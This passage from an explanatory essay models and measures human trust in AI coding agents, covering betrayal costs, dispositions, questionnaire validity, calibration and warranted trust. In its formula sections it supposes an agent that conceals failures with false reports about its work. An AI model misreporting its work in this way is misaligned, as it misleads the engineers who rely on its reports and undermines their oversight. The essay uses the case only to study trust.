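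These results weaken the case for betrayal aversion but do not refute it. A student who bet that her partner would be selfish won €15 if he was. Such bets measure how people feel about uncertainty over a betrayal, but may not measure how they feel about losing money because someone chose to profit at their expense. But Li and colleagues also cite studies that did not use such bets. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found no betrayal aversion when the probabilities were known, and Houser and colleagues found no difference between betrayal by people and random decisions by a computer.

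The computer in that comparison chose at random, so it resembles Bohnet and Zeckhauser's lottery more than a coding agent. An agent's failures may look deliberate, especially when it conceals them with a false report. People may also feel betrayed by a product because of the job they gave it. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) studied this with safety products in *Betrayal aversion: When agents of protection become agents of harm*. For an engineer, the equivalent would be an agent leaking the customer passwords she installed it to protect.

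### Three ways to extend the model

**An extra loss.** The modeler can add a betrayal cost to the trustor's losses. Let B be the extra cost of a failure that the engineer feels as betrayal, and q the share of the agent's failures that she would feel in this way. She should merge a change unread if

p > (L + qB)/(G + L + qB).

With a gain of 2 hours and a loss of 5, the threshold without betrayal is about 0.71. Suppose a false report upsets the engineer as much as losing another 4 hours, and half of the agent's failures involve a false report. Then qB is 2, and the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. If she puts the agent's chance of success at 0.75, she would merge its change if she expected only honest mistakes, but not if she expected false reports this often.

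This version also predicts what should happen if the vendor pays for all repairs. L falls to 0, and an engineer who does not mind betrayal should merge the change however likely it is to fail. An engineer whose qB is 2 still needs at least even odds that the change will work. This version can also explain why she might still refuse to depend on the colleague who apologised for his broken promise, because she would mind a second betrayal more. But a modeler can always choose a B that fits what someone did, so B has to come from a separate measurement, such as the odds she demands when a random server fault would cause the same damage.

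**A separate belief about disposition.** The modeler can divide the engineer's expectation into a belief about what the agent can do and a belief about how it tends to behave, instead of changing what she stands to lose. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses a similar division by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. They found that the everyday vocabulary of trust falls into performance trust, which concerns whether someone is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. People care mostly about performance when the trustee is a machine, but Wood argues that they sometimes have reason to consider both. If reliability were the only score, a weapons system that hits its targets reliably but ignores nearby civilians would rank above one that hits fewer because it holds back when civilians are present.

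A modeler could deal with that case by including restraint in the task. The separate belief becomes more useful when the engineer has to generalise from one task to another. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that her agent is of a kind that tends to conceal failures. Such an agent gives a false report on 20% of tasks, while an ordinary agent does so by mistake on 1%. After one false report, Bayes' rule raises the 5% to

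(0.05 × 0.20)/(0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 51%.

Her estimate of the chance of a false report on the next task then rises from about 2% to 11%, even if the agent has never done that kind of work. An honest coding mistake that both kinds of agent are equally likely to make would leave the 5% unchanged. "Disposition" here can simply mean a pattern of behaviour that carries over between tasks, so the calculation doesn't require the agent to have motives in the sense that interests Ryan. But unless the modeler also adds a betrayal cost, two agents with the same chance of success and the same losses lead to the same decision, whatever their dispositions.

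**Predictive trust only.** The modeler can also leave the formula unchanged and state that it covers only what Faulkner calls predictive trust, the expectation that someone will perform. A reader who agrees with Ryan can replace "trust" with "reliance" throughout without changing any calculations. In this version, a false report and an honest mistake have the same effect if they cause the same damage and count as the same kind of failure.

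The three versions differ in ways that an experiment could detect:

| | Extra loss | Separate belief about disposition | Predictive trust only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and a random process offer the same odds and losses | She demands better odds from the agent | She treats them alike | She treats them alike |
| The agent gives a false report | She minds it more than an honest mistake | She expects more false reports on other tasks | She counts one more failure |
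| The vendor pays for all repairs | She may still refuse to merge | She merges | She merges |
| Where it suffices | Predicting whether people will adopt an agent | Deciding what access to give an agent and what to check | Advising on one merge with known odds |

The choice also depends on whose losses count. A company that sets a rule for 500 engineers may care only about hours and customers' data, in which case it can leave B out. But to predict how many of the engineers will use the agent, it cannot ignore how they feel about being misled.

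The belief about disposition is worth including in a model of the engineer's own decision, because it changes what she should expect from the agent and therefore what she should check. The case for a betrayal penalty, B, is weaker, because the evidence comes from people dealing with people, and even there ambiguity may explain the results. A modeler can keep B in the formula and set it to zero until someone measures it with AI agents. Measuring it would mean asking engineers what odds they need before they merge a change when the possible failure is a random server fault, an honest mistake by the agent or a false report. The losses would have to be the same in all three cases, and the engineers would have to know the probabilities, so that a dislike of ambiguity could not explain a difference in their answers.

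## Testing the model: measuring trust and whether it is justified

Researchers cannot directly observe the engineer's estimate of the agent's chances or the value she puts on a lost weekend. To test the model, they have to match each part of it to something they can ask about or record.

| Part of the model | What to ask or record | What it is easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The probability the engineer gives, before she merges, that this change will do its task | Her general opinion of AI |
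| Uncertainty | How far one failure would move that probability | Her dislike of large losses |
| Outcome | The hours she would save if the change works and lose if it fails | Her estimate of how likely a failure is |
| Action | Whether she reads, merges or discards the change, and how long she takes | Her expectation |
| Trustworthiness | The share of the agent's changes that work, according to someone who has checked them all | Her opinion of the agent |

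With these records, the researcher can test the decision rule separately from the beliefs it uses. Under Coleman's condition, an engineer who gives the agent a 0.8 chance of being right should merge an ordinary change unread but not a change to the payment code. If she merges both unread, that counts against the rule, unless she misjudged her losses. A researcher with only the log of merges could not run this test, because some belief would always explain the merges.

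### When the measure does not fit the definition

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) maps 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI. It includes only articles that called what they measured "trust", whether that was an attitude, a belief, an intention or a behaviour. It also cites Oleksandra Vereschak and colleagues, who reviewed 83 articles and found that researchers borrow definitions of trust from the social sciences but do not properly carry them over into their experiments.

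Suppose a study defines trust as an attitude but measures it by the share of an agent's changes that engineers accept. The engineers read every change and accept only the sound ones. The vendor then improves the agent, raising the share of sound changes from 70% to 90%. Acceptance rises by the same amount, and the study reports a large gain in trust, although the engineers still read every change.

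A study can define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable but measure it only by asking participants whether the agent is reliable. An engineer may say that it is and still refuse to merge its payment code without reading it. The study would then record high trust, even though the engineer showed little trust by the study's own definition.

Surveys of the public have similar problems. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,397 American adults said how much of the time they think they can trust information generated by AI. 21% chose "most" or "almost all" of the time, while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". The phrase "how much of the time" makes this a question about expectation, because people can answer it by roughly estimating how often AI is right.

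In the same poll, 51% said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who trusted AI most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Someone who thinks AI is right only some of the time can still use it to find leads that she then verifies. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called the difference between use and trust a "contradiction", but like Google's "trust paradox", it is one only if using AI and trusting it are the same thing.

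Another question in the poll measured trust as willingness to do without a human check. Respondents had to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even so, 81% preferred to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, also of the university, saw this as a sign of low trust. But respondents were told to assume the tool was more accurate, so their answers don't show how accurate they expect AI to be. Wanting a human check can still be sensible, because a less accurate human may catch some of the tool's errors.

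Answers also depend on whether the question specifies a task. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount. In a later YouGov poll (2026), 32% trusted it at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones.

### What questionnaires measure

Researchers who define trust as an attitude usually measure it with a questionnaire. The one they use most often for AI is a twelve-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation. Seven items express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between the two sets of answers, so they treated trust and distrust as the two ends of one scale.

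In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The system performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car approached a crossing and did not seem to slow for a pedestrian, while the failing chatbot gave absurd answers, such as that the sky is brown. Participants rated each system from 1 to 7 on every item, which gave 2,970 sets of answers.

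Scharowski and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a given number of underlying quantities can explain the correlations between answers to different items. A model with one quantity fitted the answers badly. A model with two, trust and distrust, fitted better, but one measure of its error was still 0.103, well above the researchers' limit of 0.06. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, so people who scored high on one usually scored low on the other, but with many exceptions. The researchers therefore advise reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and never combining them.

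Two people with very different attitudes to an agent can get the same combined score. An engineer who has never used the agent answers 2 to all twelve items, because she has no grounds for trust or distrust. Reversing the five distrust items turns each of those answers into a 6, so her combined score is (7 × 2 + 5 × 6)/12, or about 3.7. Her colleague knows the agent well and has strong views both ways, averaging 5 on the trust items and 6.2 on the distrust items. Reversing the distrust items turns the 6.2 into 1.8, so his combined score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 1.8)/12, also about 3.7.

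It is less certain that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. As the researchers acknowledge, people may misread or skip over negatively worded items, which can make those items group together regardless of their content. The items also don't name a task. In one of the paper's examples, someone trusts a chatbot to write poems but double-checks its scientific references. A single scale from low to high trust might be enough to describe this person's attitudes if each item named the task.

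Trust scores on the questionnaire were higher for systems that performed well. The average was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one, and 4.10 and 2.06 for the two cars. The scores also measured more than good mood, since their correlation with positive feelings was only 0.41. But the failures were blatant, and the participants were only watching and had nothing to lose. The results do not show whether the questionnaire would detect a subtle fault in code that an engineer has to release.

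Participants in the study also rated how risky the scenario was on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the risk at 8 when the chatbot was accurate and 46 when it was not, although both conversations were about trivial facts. They seem to have combined the size of a possible loss with its probability, so a question about risk may not measure the stakes alone. Testing a model that separates p and L requires a separate question for each.

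*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later validation by McGrath, Duenser and others, supported the questionnaire's use with a range of AI applications and produced a three-item version. Scores on the short version changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted how far people *intended* to rely on it. Three items are few enough for a researcher to ask an engineer after every merge, but what people intend may differ from what they do.

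In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Edward Glaeser, David Laibson and colleagues compared what people say about trust with what they do. Harvard students answered standard survey questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, and played a version of the trust game for money. Their answers were poor predictors of whether they trusted the other player, but much better predictors of whether they were trustworthy, meaning whether they returned money. This may be because people judge others by themselves, so someone who would return the money assumes that most people would. Past trusting behaviour, such as lending things to friends, was the best predictor of trusting behaviour in the game.

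The survey questions were about people in general, while the game was about one player and a sum of money, so some mismatch is unsurprising. A researcher would do better to ask the engineer how likely she thinks this change is to work, and how many of the agent's last twenty changes she merged without reading, than to ask whether she trusts coding agents.

### Two engineers who accept 90%

A log of how many changes people accept doesn't show whether they accept the right ones. Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Dan, each receive 100 changes from an agent, of which 90 are sound and 10 are faulty. Both accept 90 and reject 10. Ruth chooses her rejections at random, which would catch one faulty change on average, while Dan catches 8.

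| | Sound changes accepted | Faulty changes accepted | Sound changes rejected | Faulty changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Dan | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Ruth's figures are averages, since she accepts 90% of the sound changes and 90% of the faulty ones. She lets through more than four times as many faults as Dan, but a study that recorded only how often each agreed with the agent would find no difference between them. It also couldn't narrow down how many faults each let through, because someone who accepts 90 of these changes may have accepted anywhere from none to all ten of the faulty ones.

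If a sound change saves 2 hours and a faulty one wastes 5, Ruth gains 81 × 2 − 9 × 5 = 117 hours and Dan gains 88 × 2 − 2 × 5 = 166. An engineer who accepted everything would gain 90 × 2 − 10 × 5 = 130, so Ruth would have done better by rejecting nothing, even though her acceptance rate exactly matches the agent's success rate.

Whether Dan *trusts* the agent depends on how he finds the faults. He may know that it struggles with code that has no tests, and reject those changes without reading them. His trust then varies with the conditions, as it should. If he instead reads every line, his acceptances result from his review and reveal little about trust. Compared with accepting everything, his selectiveness saves him 36 hours per 100 changes, so it is worthwhile only if checking takes him less than about 22 minutes per change. A researcher therefore has to record how much Dan checks as well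 as what he accepts.

In April 2026, Raees and Papangelis reviewed the measures used in 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Eight of the studies report how often people agree with the AI, a measure that cannot distinguish Ruth from Dan. Sixteen report the accuracy of people's final decisions, which would separate the two, since Ruth makes the right decision on 82 changes and Dan on 96. But an engineer who accepted every change would be right on 90, and so would score higher than Ruth without judging any of them. Many of the studies also collect ratings of trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

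Ten of the studies use a newer approach that considers only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. Suppose an engineer judges whether each of 100 changes is safe to release, then sees a reviewing agent's verdict. They disagree about 20 changes. The agent is right about 12 of these, and she changes her mind on 9 of the 12, so her *relative AI reliance* is 9/12, or 0.75. She is right about the other 8 and keeps her answer on 6, so her *relative self-reliance* is 6/8, also 0.75. An engineer who always deferred to the agent would score 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance.

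These two scores measure whether she can tell good advice from bad, but they leave out cases where she and the agent make the same mistake. They also require her to do the task herself before she sees the advice, as people did in 20 of the 22 studies. Most of the value of trusting a coding agent is that she doesn't have to do the task herself. A study with this design can measure how well people use a second opinion, but not whether they would have merged the change without reading it.

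The evidence has other limits. Twenty of the studies used members of the public or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. The measures also treat advice as either right or wrong, while a change to a product may be mostly right, or correct but hard to maintain.

### Calibration

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Calibration matters in practice because people who trust an AI system too much may misuse it, while those who trust it too little may not use it at all (Mehrotra, 2024, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*).

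If trust is a stated probability, calibration is easy to test. The researcher collects every change the engineer gave a probability of 0.8 and counts how many worked. If about 80% did, she is well calibrated at that level.

An engineer can be well calibrated and still miss differences between cases. In the earlier example of tested and untested code, an engineer who gives every change the overall figure of 0.88 is right on average, and so is one who gives 0.95 to changes in tested code and 0.6 to the rest. In Lee and See's terms, the second engineer's trust has better *resolution*, meaning that it distinguishes more finely between levels of capability.

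### Warranted trust

Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes a user who trusts an AI system because it has an attractive interface. The system may well be good, since a company with a large budget can pay for both a good model and a good interface. But the user would trust it just as much if its predictions became worse. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this definition, trust in an excellent system can be unwarranted, although this does not harm the user as long as the system remains excellent.

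They describe two ways trustworthiness can cause trust. In *intrinsic* trust, the user understands how the system reaches its answers, and its reasoning matches her idea of how the task should be done. In *extrinsic* trust, she relies on its record, on tests or on an expert's opinion. The engineer's trust is intrinsic if she sees that the agent reads the surrounding code before editing it, and extrinsic if she counts its past successes. The extrinsic route fails if the cases in the record differ from those she now faces.

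Warranted trust differs slightly from justified trust. Trust based on a convincing but forged performance report may be justified, but it is unwarranted because the agent's real quality did not produce it. Trust can also be warranted without being justified. Suppose better agents happen to write longer reports, and the engineer trusts long reports for no good reason. The agent's quality then causes her trust through the length of its reports, but she has no evidence to justify it.

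To find out whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much the user trusts the system.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure her trust again.

The test can distinguish Ruth from Dan even if the researcher sees only their acceptance rates, because only Dan's rate changes with the agent's quality. Suppose the researcher secretly replaces the agent with one that is right only 60% of the time. Ruth still accepts 90 of 100 changes, of which 36 are now faulty. If Dan still rejects 80% of the faulty changes and about 2% of the sound ones, he accepts about 67, of which 8 are faulty.

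Jacovi and colleagues measure warranted trust by how much trust changes, but a larger change is not always better. If the agent's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the engineer's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, her trust has responded strongly, but her estimate is now 0.5 too low. The researcher should compare the new estimate with the new success rate as well as with the old estimate.

If the engineer's trust does not change, the result is also ambiguous. Like the students who never learned the correct answers, she may not have found out how good the advice is, so the researcher has to give her a realistic chance to notice the change in its quality before measuring her trust again.

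The test becomes more informative if the researcher also varies something that should not matter. She could give some engineers a polished interface and others a plain one, and give half of each group a weaker agent. If the plain interface lowered the engineers' estimates by 0.2 and the weaker agent lowered them by only 0.05, their trust would depend mostly on the interface rather than on the agent's ability. This could happen even with experts. Jacovi and colleagues cite one study in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate, and another in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

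Such a test needs real stakes, since without risk there is no trust to measure. Researchers rarely meet this requirement, as Jacovi and colleagues illustrate with ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations of language models. They sorted the datasets by how long the texts take to read and whether a wrong answer could harm anyone, and found only two or three suitable for studying trust. But researchers cannot create real stakes by releasing faulty code to customers just to see whether an engineer notices. One solution is to plant the faults in real work and have a reviewer remove them before release, without telling the engineer about the reviewer.

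### A formula for the gap

Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, try to combine a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness in one formula. They call the actual part intrinsic trustworthiness, Tᵢ, which is the share of the qualities needed for a task that the system really has. A robot that pours water needs, for instance, a working grip, enough freedom of movement and a way to see the glass. Perceived trustworthiness, Tₚ, depends on how well the system's visible behaviour matches what an observer expects. If the robot moves awkwardly, the observer becomes less certain that it will succeed, and Tₚ falls. Overall trustworthiness is

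T = 1/(1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|).

T is 1 when the two parts are equal and falls as the difference between them grows. If both parts lie between 0 and 1, T is at least 0.5.

| The system | Tᵢ | Tₚ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, and users know it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Useless, and users know it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Excellent, but users think it useless | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Useless, but users think it excellent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

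The formula therefore gives the highest score to a useless agent that nobody trusts. This makes sense for a measure of calibration but not for one of trustworthiness. It also conflicts with the principle Bisconti and colleagues want the formula to express, that trustworthiness rises as behaviour comes closer to expectations. If a poor agent has a Tᵢ of 0.3 and its reports become so polished that Tₚ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, T falls from 1 to about 0.63. The lower score correctly signals misplaced trust, but it contradicts the principle.

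T also fails to distinguish too much trust from too little. It is 0.5 in both of the last two rows of the table, but an engineer who ignores an excellent agent loses some time, while one who relies on a useless agent may lose her customers' data. A modeler can correct this by keeping the sign of the difference, so that Tₚ − Tᵢ is positive when people trust too much and negative when they trust too little.

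Counting qualities is also a crude way to measure Tᵢ. An agent with nine of the ten qualities it needs has a Tᵢ of 0.9, even if the missing quality is permission to edit the code and the agent therefore always fails. In the engineer's case, it would be better to use the agent's success rate for Tᵢ and her stated probability for Tₚ. Bisconti and colleagues had not yet tested their formula, and they acknowledge that it covers only one moment and one observer. The formula also cannot replace the test for warranted trust, because Tₚ may equal Tᵢ even when a user's good opinion comes entirely from the interface.

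### A checklist

The signs below suggest that a study or a model has confused trust with something else.

| Sign | What it has probably captured instead |
|---|---|
| An engineer whose manager orders her to merge everything would get the highest score | Reliance |
| The score rises when the agent improves, although users still read every change | Reliance on good work after checking it |
| Participants had nothing to lose, or no alternative to the system | Reliance, or an opinion with no consequences |
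| A friendlier voice or a tidier interface raises the score, but worse work does not lower it | Liking |
| The questions ask whether the system is pleasant or impressive, and name no task | Liking |
| Someone could calculate the score from the system's test results without asking or observing a single user | Trustworthiness |
| By definition, nobody can trust a system that does not deserve it | Trustworthiness |
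| The score is highest when opinion matches quality, even if the system is useless and everyone knows it | Calibration |
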